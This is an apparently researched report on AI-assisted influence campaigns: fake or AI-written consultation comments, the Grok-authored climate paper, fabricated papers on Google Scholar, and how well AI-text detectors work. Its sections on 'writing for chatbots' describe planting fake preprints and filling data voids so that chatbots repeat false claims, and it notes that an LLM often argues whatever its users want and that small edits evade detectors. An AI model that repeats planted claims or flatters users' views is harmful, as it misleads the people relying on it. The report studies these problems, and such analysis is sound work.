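Public consultations usually accept responses from anyone, and LLMs make it easy to write them in large numbers. Organised campaigns were flooding some consultations long before LLMs existed, and several recent floods that newspapers blamed on AI may not have involved any. The best-documented use of AI was in a 2026 European Union consultation on tobacco, where a tool from the cigarette maker Philip Morris International wrote responses for members of the public to send under their own names.

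People who say that AI has flooded a consultation usually make three claims: that the comments are fake, that an AI wrote them, and that they influenced the decision. Investigators can look for fake comments by asking the supposed senders or by tracing submissions to a few computers. Evidence that an AI wrote them has to come from the operator, the software or the text. Influence is the hardest to establish, because officials rarely explain how much weight they gave to the emails they received.

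### Floods without AI

The UK government's 2012 consultation on plain packaging for cigarettes received 668,433 responses, of which 665,989 came from organised campaigns and 2,444 from everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). A campaign response is typically a form letter or petition that an organiser writes and a supporter signs, so the campaign responses were not necessarily forged.

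A US public consultation was flooded with fake comments in 2017, without the use of LLMs. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, received more than 20 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and the New York attorney general later concluded that most of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that filed millions of comments supporting the repeal in the names of people who hadn't agreed to them, and a college student had filed millions opposing it under invented names.

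In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) examined 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 US rulemaking dockets, the public files that agencies keep on proposed rules. Much of the total came from a small number of dockets with very large, organised responses. The average number of comments rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. But most of the second period came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the increase alone is poor evidence of AI use.

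### The British vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government consulted the public on a gradual ban on tobacco sales to younger generations and new limits on vapes. It received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care judged that 90,835 of them, or 76%, came from bots (automated programs), and analysed only the remaining 27,921.

According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), officials flagged responses whose data didn't match the path a person would have taken when filling in the form by hand. Many of these responses were also duplicates and arrived in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses.

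Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, public health researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, obtained more details under freedom of information law and published them in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the flagged responses contained only ticked boxes. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the responses they accepted as genuine supported them.

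The evidence of fakery is strong, although outsiders can't fully check it. The department has not disclosed its exact detection methods and refused to release the technical data behind them, so Maani and Gilmore had to rely on its classification. Still, it is unlikely that 90,833 real people each answered only three questions on a long form.

Nobody has identified the sender. Sellers of disposable vapes had an obvious motive. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and is consistent with the tobacco industry's past behaviour, but they concede that their data can't establish who was responsible, what the sender intended or whether a company paid.

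There is no evidence that the sender used generative AI. *The Guardian* attributed the submissions to AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology behind them, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) refers only to bots. An LLM wasn't needed because the task involved no writing, and a short script could tick three boxes 90,000 times.

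The flood also failed. The department threw the responses out, and the restrictions on disposable vapes went ahead.

A campaign that used an LLM could have been much harder to catch. The form had 27 boxes for written answers of up to 300 words each. Officials used software to group individuals' answers by their wording, and at least two officials then reviewed each group alongside some sample quotations. If someone had written thousands of varied objections in those boxes and sent them slowly from many addresses, the objections might well have appeared in the official summary as themes the public had raised.

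### Gas heaters in California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules. The rules would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with fewer than ten comments on a typical agenda item.

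The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation published in GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid.

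District staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it. Takemura also reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, and that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted.

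The three denials suggest that at least some of the comments were falsely attributed. But five replies are too few to tell whether the campaign forged a few dozen comments or most of them, and the shared address may only mean that CiviClick sends emails on behalf of people who have agreed. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 emails would have required roughly 4% of them to agree, which doesn't seem impossible.

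The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker still. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial and wants a formal investigation. His request is reasonable, but the headline "AI-Generated Comments" goes further than the investigation's findings, because according to the story itself it is unclear how the campaign used AI.

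Klink said in a sponsored trade magazine article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". As a consultant, Klink has a commercial reason to say this, but people inside the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board.

But the board had many other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The region's top federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and a federal appeals court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley two years earlier. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, so even a small effect from the emails could have been decisive, but nobody can separate that effect from the other influences.

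CiviClick has faced similar questions in North Carolina over emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents and found that those people hadn't sent the emails.

The evidence of false attribution is somewhat better in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering a delay to rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters raising concerns about the rules came from Speak4, a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent a comment. Speak4 advertises its AI capability, but it is unclear whether the company used AI to write the letters.

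The letters called for more analysis of the economic effects before the rules took effect, and in spring 2026 the agency's staff recommended a one-year delay. The Bay Area Council claimed victory. The tobacco industry's campaigns also called for more study, with the aim of delaying regulation. But regulators can have good reasons to study costs that fall on millions of households, and the timing doesn't prove that the letters caused the recommendation.

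Chevron, a member of the Bay Area Council, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron did not respond to Green's request for comment, and the council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the Speak4 emails to 2025, so at least some were probably sent before the payment. The money may have supported a later stage of the campaign or something else.

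Officials in Ohio have also received apparently fake comments that promote fossil fuels and attack renewable energy. Some of the supposed authors had not authorised the comments, and others don't seem to exist. Regulators have done little about it, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### Philip Morris's letter-writing tool

The evidence of AI use is much stronger in the EU. In 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked for written comments before revising its rules on tobacco products and advertising. It received more than 80,000 comments in a month, while 97% of similar consultations receive fewer than 1,000.

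Philip Morris had put up yellow posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a QR code. The code led to an online questionnaire about whether people smoked, which products they used and which issues mattered to them. An AI tool then turned their answers into a first-person statement they could submit to the Commission.

The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative programme Pointer examined more than 65,000 of the comments, from 15 countries, using the AI-text detector Pangram and additional statistical models. They judged 35% of these comments, and 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands, very likely to be entirely AI-written (NL Times, *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s*, 2026).

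These figures don't show how many comments came from Philip Morris's tool, because people also use ordinary chatbots to write to officials. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) makes the same distinction, even though the committee campaigns against the industry. The journalists linked 370 Dutch comments to the tool with high confidence. A looser estimate attributes about 700 to it, or nine in ten Dutch comments. That is more than the roughly 560 that the journalists judged to be entirely AI-written. Both figures could be right if many people edited the tool's text, but 370 is the safer estimate of the tool's use.

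Only six of those 370 comments supported stricter rules. The tool's design helps explain this. Users could choose from 12 "important aspects", and 11 of them produced arguments against stricter rules. When the journalists ran automated tests, the tool often added arguments the user had not selected, such as the claim that stricter rules could backfire.

Philip Morris denied steering anyone. The company said it had used standard AI settings to make the text readable and called the campaign "a legitimate contribution" to the democratic process, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, reports that the company also said users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. When the company launched the platform, it announced publicly that the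 tool used AI.

Users' freedom to edit doesn't answer the complaint about the options the tool offered, which included very little for a supporter of the new rules. The anti-tobacco site TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Dutch advertising watchdog ruled that the campaign and the tool were strongly steering and breached the national ban on tobacco advertising. The watchdog pointed to the opening line, "Your freedom of choice is at risk", and to the tool's repeated references to "less harmful alternatives".

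As far as anyone knows, most of the commenters were real people. The Commission's website requires an account with an email address and two-factor verification, so this case is closer to what Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda than to the forgeries in California. Many of the users probably opposed the rules, since the campaign recruited them in tobacco shops. But the comments misleadingly made it appear that thousands of citizens had independently arrived at the same arguments. Philip Morris's name appeared on the campaign, so the sponsor wasn't entirely hidden, though the National Committee Against Smoking says the name was only in small print.

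Other companies may have done the same. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, asserts that British American Tobacco used a similar AI tool, but this is much weaker evidence than the journalists' analysis of Philip Morris's tool.

The Commission said it was "very concerned", condemned the alleged attempts to steer responses and promised to take AI campaigns into account when it weighed the comments. In October it published a summary of the 41,694 responses to a separate questionnaire on the same laws. Beckett, in *A story of two consultations*, complains that the summary ignored the 82,087 written comments. Beckett writes for a site that favours vapes and nicotine pouches as substitutes for cigarettes, and suspects that the Commission disliked the commenters' views. The Commission could still use the comments elsewhere, but there is no sign so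 far that they have moved it towards the industry's position.

Beckett also cites an analysis in which 88% of the written comments opposed restrictions on snus and nicotine pouches, while only 20% opposed restrictions on cigarettes. This could accurately reflect what nicotine users think. But Philip Morris sells these alternatives and built a tool that repeatedly mentioned them, so the gap may be partly due to the options the tool presented. It is now hard to find out what the same people would have written without it.

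### When the crowd may be real

Critics of the industry can also be too quick to call responses fake. In late 2025 the Commission received 18,480 responses to a plan for higher tobacco and nicotine taxes, most of them hostile. The consultancy Impact Unfiltered alleged that thousands used terms coined by the tobacco industry, including "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* objects that public health experts have used "harm reduction" for decades and that "illicit trade" is a common synonym for the black market.

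The magazine also cites an analysis by Beckett's site, Clearing the Air, which found little repeated text, no suspicious bursts of submissions and only 133 responses from copy-and-paste campaigns. Each of the two suspect phrases appeared in fewer than 1,500 responses, whereas Impact Unfiltered had counted more than 6,000 with industry terms.

A Commission tax official, David Boublil, nevertheless suspected coordination. According to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*, thousands of pro-industry responses arrived in the final hours, along with apparently fake submissions in the names of public health experts. This conflicts with Clearing the Air's finding about timing, but the submissions are public, so independent researchers should be able to settle that question.

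Varied wording is now weak evidence of whether comments are genuine, because LLMs can vary their wording as people do. Clearing the Air's finding is therefore compatible with both a real crowd and a competent AI campaign. Showing that the comments were fake would take other evidence, such as people denying that they sent them.

A large response can also be genuine or come from the other side. The Critic notes that 4.6 million people answered an EU consultation on changing the clocks in 2018, presumably because the question affected their daily lives. An EU consultation on corporate governance in 2021 received 473,461 responses, and Clearing the Air attributes 99.9% of them to copy-and-paste forms from large campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth. Form letters from vapers should count as participation if those from environmentalists do, provided the signatories know what they are signing.

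Opponents of the Trump administration's policies have filled some of the largest recent US dockets. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed changes to how the government awards research grants, and the Census Bureau proposed new rules on whom to count. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who handled public comments, report that each proposal drew more than 100,000 comments, although earlier versions attracted little attention. They say the grants proposal puts political influence above peer review, which would be enough to make many scientists comment.

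Even these totals warrant some caution. Analysts told *Science* that an early count implying 500,000 people had commented on the grants proposal was probably wrong. Until recently, someone could raise the website's running total of submitted comments to any number. Marcum and Paine therefore used published comments, which leave out any that an agency withholds.

### Does the number of comments sway decisions?

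The cases differ a lot in how much investigators have been able to establish.

| Case | Fake or unauthorised comments | Written by AI | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality, 2017 | Strong evidence | No sign of it | Unclear |
| UK vaping, 2023 | Strong evidence, though outsiders can't fully check it | No evidence | None apparent, as officials excluded them |
| Southern California heaters, 2025 | Some evidence: three denials | Weak evidence, and the firm denies it | Plausible but unproven |
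| Bay Area heaters, 2025–26 | Moderate evidence: ten denials | Weak evidence: the firm advertises AI | Plausible but unproven |
| Ohio energy | Reported, but of unknown extent | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU tobacco tax, 2025 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU tobacco rules, 2026 | Mostly real senders, with steered text | Strong evidence | None visible so far |

No case combines strong evidence of fakery, AI use and influence, partly because investigators are less likely to find well-hidden campaigns. Maani told *The Guardian* that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The known cases involved three questions answered 90,000 times, citizens who denied sending emails, and posters in shop windows.

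An early test suggests that officials would struggle to notice machine-written comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model much weaker than today's to write comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A federal website accepted the comments, and people Weiss asked to pick out the machine-written ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told officials about the comments so that they wouldn't affect the decision.

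Elected politicians may be no better at spotting such messages. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, sent American state legislators emails about policy, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. The legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the others. The replies suggest that most of the legislators took the senders for constituents, though they don't show that the emails changed any votes.

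Noticing a flood of synthetic comments matters less if volume doesn't sway officials. American law requires federal agencies to consider the substance of comments, but Marcum and Paine point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs rulemaking, doesn't require them to consider the number. Steven Balla and colleagues found that the Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass comment campaigns than to detailed technical comments. On this evidence, 20,000 emails complaining about costs should achieve little at a federal agency, while a single well-argued objection could force it to revise an analysis.

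This is only partly reassuring, because LLMs can write technical objections too. The campaign most likely to influence the Environmental Protection Agency might consist of 50 long comments that each attack a different assumption in the agency's analysis. Staff would have to answer the significant ones whether or not a human wrote them.

The number of comments probably matters more at smaller bodies with elected members. The Southern California board consists of elected and appointed officials, many of whom have voters to think about, and its staff normally see a handful of comments on an item. The Bay Area campaign needed only dozens of letters to look like local concern. A campaigner could have written that many by hand in a week, so AI saves little work on any one decision. It could save much more for a firm that wants to do the same at hundreds of local boards at once.

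When a campaign is exposed, it can also harm the people it claims to represent. Once the Commission knew that a Philip Morris tool had written some of the comments, it had a reason to discount them all, including those that former smokers had written themselves. Philip Morris now complains that critics are using the affair to dismiss thousands of citizens. The complaint is self-serving, but some of those citizens would have a fair grievance against both the company and the Commission.

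## Can AI produce counterfeit science?

One convincing fake paper could help a campaign more than thousands of emailed comments, because officials treat scientific papers as evidence but can discount public comments as opinion. Some researchers and students already publish papers that an LLM partly wrote, without disclosing it. Most of them probably want a longer publication list or a degree, and there is little evidence that doubt campaigns have ordered such papers. The closest known case is a climate paper from March 2025 whose lead author was an AI model.

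### The Grok climate paper

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) lists Grok 3 beta, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first of its five authors. The paper reviews earlier research and concludes that natural causes, such as changes in the Sun, explain global warming better than human emissions of carbon dioxide (CO₂) do.

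One of the paper's main arguments is that people emit only about 4% of the carbon that enters the air each year. This is roughly true, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion. Oceans, soils and plants release more than 20 times as much carbon as people do, but they take even more back. By the paper's own figures, oceans and land absorb about 8 billion of the 10 billion tonnes of carbon that people emit each year, so they can't be the source of the increase.

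Cohler and colleagues also argue that CO₂ stays in the air for only three to five years, too short a time for human emissions to build up. An individual molecule does leave the air about that quickly, but another from the ocean or a plant usually replaces it, so the total stays the same.

According to the note on author contributions, Grok wrote the whole manuscript. It revised its assessment after the human authors pointed out that it had left out recent papers by Hermann Harde and by Willie Soon, who is one of them. They call the result Grok's "true belief". The revised assessment is weak evidence of neutrality, since an LLM will often argue for whatever its users want, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. The human authors also had to correct many of Grok's references, and they missed some. In the conclusion, a citation for one of Harde's studies leads to a paper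 on ice cores, and a citation for one of Soon's leads to a US temperature dataset.

The paper appeared in *Science of Climate Change*, a journal founded in 2021 to publish work that contradicts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Harde is its editor-in-chief. The journal accepted the paper 12 days after submission. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that the publisher is a Norwegian group opposed to mainstream climate science, and that the journal was missing from three databases of scientific literature.

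Promoters made a selling point of the AI author. Robert Malone, a well-known source of false claims about vaccines, shared the paper in a blog post that got more than a million views. A website called Slay News announced that the study had confirmed climate change was "a hoax", and one viral post carried the headline "the climate scam is over", according to Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?*

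Debora Weber-Wulff, a computing professor who studies academic integrity, told Science Feedback that serious peer review takes longer than 12 days and that an AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. Jacob, a reporter for the news agency AFP, interviewed experts who disputed the paper's references and the idea that an AI author makes research neutral. The authors called Jacob's article a "baseless, politically motivated attack" and demanded a retraction and an apology, according to Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*.

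The paper is wrong because of its mistakes about the carbon cycle, and it would be just as wrong if a person had written it. The objections to the journal and the AI author are only reasons for suspicion.

### Is this the start of a flood?

In *Flooding the academic zone with shit?*, Acquier and Cossey (2025) use the Grok paper to introduce the term "academic deepfake". They define it as content made with generative AI to mimic academic work realistically, "with the intention to confuse or deceive audiences". They expect such fakes to multiply because AI makes them easy to produce, refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making one, and readers have limited attention.

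The point about cost is sound, but the predicted flood of papers is extrapolated from a single example. *Science of Climate Change* had published similar arguments by human authors for years, so AI didn't create this outlet or its message. The Grok paper also owed much of its audience to a popular blogger and the novelty of its lead author. A hundredth such paper would not be novel, and it would lack that publicity unless another blogger took it up.

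The paper makes the typical arguments of a doubt campaign, but it may not fit Acquier and Cossey's definition. Its authors named Grok on the first page and may sincerely believe their conclusions. Acquier and Cossey point out that Willie Soon had received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry, but the paper declares no specific funding, and nobody has shown that a company asked for it.

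Acquier and Cossey's stronger point is that most academics will ignore such papers, because rebutting each one takes too long and may lend it credibility. This does specialists little harm, since they already know which journals to trust. But journalists, legislators and researchers in other fields often don't, and may see only that a peer-reviewed paper disagrees with the IPCC.

### Fabricated papers in Google Scholar

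In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar for papers that still contained the stock chatbot phrases "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They found 227 papers. After reading them all, they judged that 88 had used AI legitimately or openly and 139 had used it deceptively or without disclosure.

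| Where the 139 papers appeared | All topics | Environment or health |
|---|---|---|
| Journals listed in major databases | 19 | 7 |
| Other journals | 89 | 31 |
| Student papers | 19 | 4 |
| Working papers | 12 | 5 |

Haider and colleagues warn of "evidence hacking", a coordinated and malicious effort to manipulate the evidence society relies on. They report that 57% of the questionable papers were on policy-relevant subjects open to such manipulation. But this figure includes computing, the largest of the three subjects they counted. Environment and health together made up 34%, and one cluster of those papers was about fish farming and aquatic medicinal plants, topics that few campaigns to spread doubt would fund.

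The search could find only the most careless authors, so the true number of such papers in 2024 was certainly higher than 139. The search also can't show what share of all research is fabricated. Authors have probably since become better at deleting these phrases, and newer models may produce them less often. So the same search could find fewer papers today even if the practice has grown.

Haider and colleagues didn't establish why people wrote the papers, but they link the problem to the pressure on academics to "publish or perish". Someone who needs a publication for a degree or a promotion can usually make do with any plausible result and would rather nobody examined it, whereas a doubt campaigner needs a particular conclusion and wants as many people as possible to hear it. A student who leaves a chatbot's apology in a thesis is almost certainly trying to get a degree rather than spread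 doubt.

Campaigns to spread doubt can use papers that people wrote to advance their careers. Careless AI-written papers would give the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model many more misleading results to choose from.

A letter to a journal would be even easier to fake because it needs no data, but a campaign would still have to find a credentialed person to sign it.

### Writing for chatbots

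A campaign can also publish material for AI systems to repeat. A developer may collect the text when training a new model, though it can take months or years for the text to affect the model's answers. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the page and use it in an answer the day it is published. This second route is most likely to work in a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little.

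In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and colleagues tested this by inventing a disease. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", a supposed eye condition caused by screens. They made the hoax obvious by giving the lead author a name that translates as "lying loser" and stating in one preprint that the entire paper was made up.

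By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some chatbots mentioned it when people asked only about discoloured eyelids.

This is good evidence that planting fake preprints can work, because the disease did not exist until the researchers invented it. But that also made the test easy, since no reliable source contradicted the preprints. Getting a chatbot to say that smoking is safe would mean competing with decades of medical research. A newly regulated chemical with only a handful of published studies is closer to the bixonimania case, and many doubt campaigns concern such products.

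### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt at planting may be the pro-Russian Pravda network, whose little-visited websites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report in the AI Incident Database by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them, according to The Decoder.

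Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, with four copies of each in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

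Almost all the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids more than successful manipulation. This seems to explain when the chatbots went wrong, but it gives little reassurance that planting won't work. A campaigner can find data voids and fill them, or create one by coining a new term, as the Swedish researchers did.

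In 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, the chatbot didn't use the link to support the false claim. But about a third of those 30 presented the site as part of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues don't count these answers as supporting disinformation, which is reasonable for a claim about secret laboratories in Ukraine. But the same kind of answer would serve a company that only wants its product's harms to look disputed.

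*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), the largest of these audits, also found little repetition of propaganda. Greene and Shapiro generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even when the questions came from the propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it. The rate was lower for questions from ordinary news. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

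Other audits in 2026 found higher rates by choosing harder questions. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian front. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated "contested or false" claims in about 70% of their 128 answers. "Contested" is a broad category and 128 answers is a small sample, but the result suggests that newer models still perform poorly on such topics.

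These results are compatible because most people asking ordinary questions will rarely see planted claims, while someone asking about an obscure subject may see them often. The wording of the question also matters. In an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to manipulative ones, according to The Insider.

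The sources AI assistants cite also vary by language. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4% of Latvian ones. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain all of them. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

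If the same holds for commercial campaigns, a trade association's own website might influence chatbots more than hundreds of fake ones. But all these audits were about war, foreign policy and elections, so they are only indirect evidence about health or climate.

### What expert review still catches

Fabricated papers can reach officials through an ordinary literature search. Google Scholar lists them next to reliable research and offers no filter for peer review. They are also difficult to remove once other sites have copied them. Haider and colleagues found the 27 environmental papers they studied at 56 other web addresses.

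Researchers can then make a fake look more credible by citing it. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the bixonimania preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which later retracted the paper. Anyone who read only the *Cureus* paper would have seen the disease presented as real in a real journal, without the jokes that gave the hoax away.

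Someone can also send a paper straight to lawmakers. A copy of the Grok paper is on the Alaska Legislature's document server. It is unclear who filed it or for which bill, and there is no sign that any legislator relied on it. But a committee that receives such a paper may have no climate scientist to explain what is wrong with the 4% argument.

A specialist would spot that mistake quickly. Experts who assess a whole field also compare each paper with many others, so one fake is unlikely to change the conclusion of an IPCC report. They can check whether the authors exist, whether the references support the text and whether anyone has repeated the result.

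Reviewers are less likely to catch a competent fake that fits with other research. They can miss even obvious signs of AI use. Nineteen of the papers Haider and colleagues examined appeared in journals listed in major databases with a chatbot's stock phrase still in the text.

Invented data would be harder to spot than leftover phrases. It could also defeat the protection that large studies offer against selective evidence, because a forger can claim 10,000 patients as easily as 100. A reviewer who trusts the reported sample size would give the fake more weight than a genuine small study. To catch the forgery, the reviewer would have to ask for the original records or contact the hospital where the study supposedly took place.

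## How reliably can synthetic advocacy be detected?

Software can now tell quite reliably whether an AI wrote several hundred words of English. This only partly helps an agency, because plenty of real people use AI to write, and the agency mainly needs to know whether its commenters exist and agreed to what someone sent in their names. Investigators can also look for signs that one organiser is behind many accounts or submissions, or ask the named commenters, though none of these methods reveals who paid.

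### Was AI used?

Most AI-text detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI-written text. They score each new text and classify it as AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) but lets more AI text through. Other detectors measure how predictable the words are, because LLMs tend to pick likely ones.

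General-purpose LLMs can now detect AI-written text about as well as specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time with a simple prompt asking who wrote it. The 36,427 documents included essays, news articles and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

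One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the research organisation Epoch AI got similar results. It ran the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the AI text generated from a basic prompt.

*Watching the detectors* (2026), from the University of Florida, reports less favourable results. Researchers took about 6,000 computer security papers from before ChatGPT, had LLMs write versions of them, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the share of AI text missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%. Patrick Traynor, one of the researchers, concluded that nobody should use these tools to decide cases that affect people's careers.

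Two of the five detectors did well, so the wide range is mainly a reason to check which one an agency uses. The more serious problem is that small changes to the AI text made detection much less reliable. Epoch AI similarly found that when the AI text was less typical of the model that wrote it, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of it overall and about a quarter of the scientific writing. Detailed technical objections, which are the most likely to make a regulator revise an analysis, may therefore be among the hardest comments to classify.

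### Short, edited and non-native writing

The documents in Desai and colleagues' tests averaged 751 words, whereas an emailed objection may be only a few sentences. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the detector Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of AI texts, but only 32% when the texts were 50 words long. Another detector, RADAR, seemed to improve on short texts, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of the human-written ones.

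Commercial detectors also lose accuracy below 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's account of an experiment by Jabarian and Imas (2025), although The Decoder's account of the same experiment reports that Pangram's error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the paper on the experiment, suggests that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it will tolerate and then compare detectors at that rate. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector tested that stayed accurate.

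Edited text is harder to judge because people disagree about how much help makes a text AI-written. In one comparison in *SnapJudge* (2026), the most sensitive detector flagged 8% of passages barely polished by an AI and 65% of heavily polished ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found higher rates for lightly edited text, using scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but after light editing by an AI, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. "Light" editing can mean anything from moving a few commas to rewording most sentences, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

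Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict for text that seems partly human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among admissions essays from before ChatGPT when only an "AI" verdict counted, but many more when "mixed" counted too. An agency that treats both verdicts as proof of AI use will wrongly accuse more people.

Many critics worry that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) warns that this result may not apply to current systems. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts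 under 300 words. However, Turnitin has a commercial interest in detection, and many public comments are shorter than 300 words.

The bias also depends on the language. Liang's team attributed the bias to the predictable wording of non-native English, but *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers.

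The best detectors have probably become much less biased against people writing in a second language. One flagged none of 9,687 human documents, so it can't be biased against many of the people who wrote them, though that is less reassuring if few of those people were writing in a second language. Weaker detectors remain risky. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, and found that false positive rates differed widely between detectors on the same human texts.

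### Watermarks

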